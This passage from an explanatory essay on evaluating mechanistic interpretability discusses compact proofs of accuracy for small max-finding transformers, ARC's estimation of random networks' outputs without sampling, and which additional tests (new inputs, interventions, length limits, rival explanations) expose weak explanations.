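Their networks are tiny transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The mechanism is a single attention head that gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it. If the input is 12, 47, 50 and 31, 50 gets about 98 percent of the attention, and the network outputs 50.

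There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and the first proof runs the model on all of them. The second uses the fact that the network consists of three separate paths to show that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four. The third proof also uses the mechanism itself. The table gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations in each proof and the accuracy it guarantees, averaged over 151 networks.

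| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the three paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

Knowing the three paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five points. Knowing the full mechanism makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points, because the network follows this simple account only approximately.

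The proof assumes the worst possible case wherever the explanation leaves something out, so a false explanation can produce a weak guarantee, perhaps close to zero, but not a false one. Gross and colleagues found that, for proofs of about the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the simple account more closely.

A weak guarantee is harder to interpret because it depends on the mathematician's skill as well as on the explanation. Leaving out one algebraic trick for combining the worst cases lowers the third proof's guarantee from 70.2 to 34.9 percent. When Gross and colleagues assumed the worst about several small unexplained errors at once, the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became useless. This may be a serious obstacle for larger networks, whose errors could combine across many layers. A guarantee about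 average accuracy also does not predict which answers will be wrong.

ARC asks for a good estimate rather than a proof. If 10,000 runs would determine a network's refusal rate to within about half a percentage point, an algorithm that uses the explanation should do at least as well in the same computing time, without sampling. ARC noticed that an explanation could meet the first version of this standard if it simply contained the refusal rate, which is another case of leakage. The remedy, similar to asking about a new input, is to have the algorithm answer randomly chosen questions about the network, so that one memorized answer doesn't help.

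ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports the first substantial success, a method that estimates a network's average output from its parameters without running it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It was especially good at rare events. With about as much arithmetic as *N* runs of the network, it could sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30 percent. So far, the method works only for networks with random parameters. Training creates the structure that people want to understand, and ARC expects that structure to be much more difficult to handle.

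### Which test exposes which mistake

Each way of earning a high score without a good explanation calls for a different additional test.

| Additional test | What it can expose | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs from a new distribution | A rule that fits only because two things usually occur together | A copy, or a correlation that also holds on the new inputs |
| Interventions | A trace that predicts the behavior without causing it | A copy, or one of several routes to the same behavior |
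| A limit on length or effort | A copy, or a long list of past cases | A short rule that is false but usually right |
| Rival explanations | Plausible reasons that any outsider could give | Two explanations that make all the same predictions |

New inputs help only if they separate things that occurred together in the earlier inputs. For the translation neuron, sentences on unfamiliar topics might not help unless they mention female doctors or male nurses.

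Researchers need to test an activation both by adding it and by removing it. If adding it produces the behavior, the activation is sufficient in the cases tested. Removing it from runs that show the behavior tests whether it is also necessary. Researchers should repeat both tests on unfamiliar inputs, where backup routes in the model may no longer compensate for the removal.

The fairest comparison is between explanations of the same length, with the same limits on what the predictor may compute. The limits on computation are needed because a predictor with unlimited computing time and access to the parameters can always copy the model, however short the written explanation is.

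The best comparison for an explanation depends on the claim being tested. The reasons a model gives for its own behavior should be compared with reasons given by another model, and descriptions of learned features with descriptions from a network with random parameters. To compare two explanations with each other, researchers should look for inputs on which their predictions differ. Suppose the debt rule and the postcode rule give different predictions for one applicant in 100. A random sample of 100 applicants has a 37 percent chance of containing no such applicant. If researchers instead chose 20 applicants for whom the predictions differ, all 20 would help show which rule better predicts the model's behavior.

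Sometimes two explanations make the same predictions for every input and intervention that anyone can try. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state which alternatives their evidence leaves open, instead of presenting one of them as *the* mechanism.
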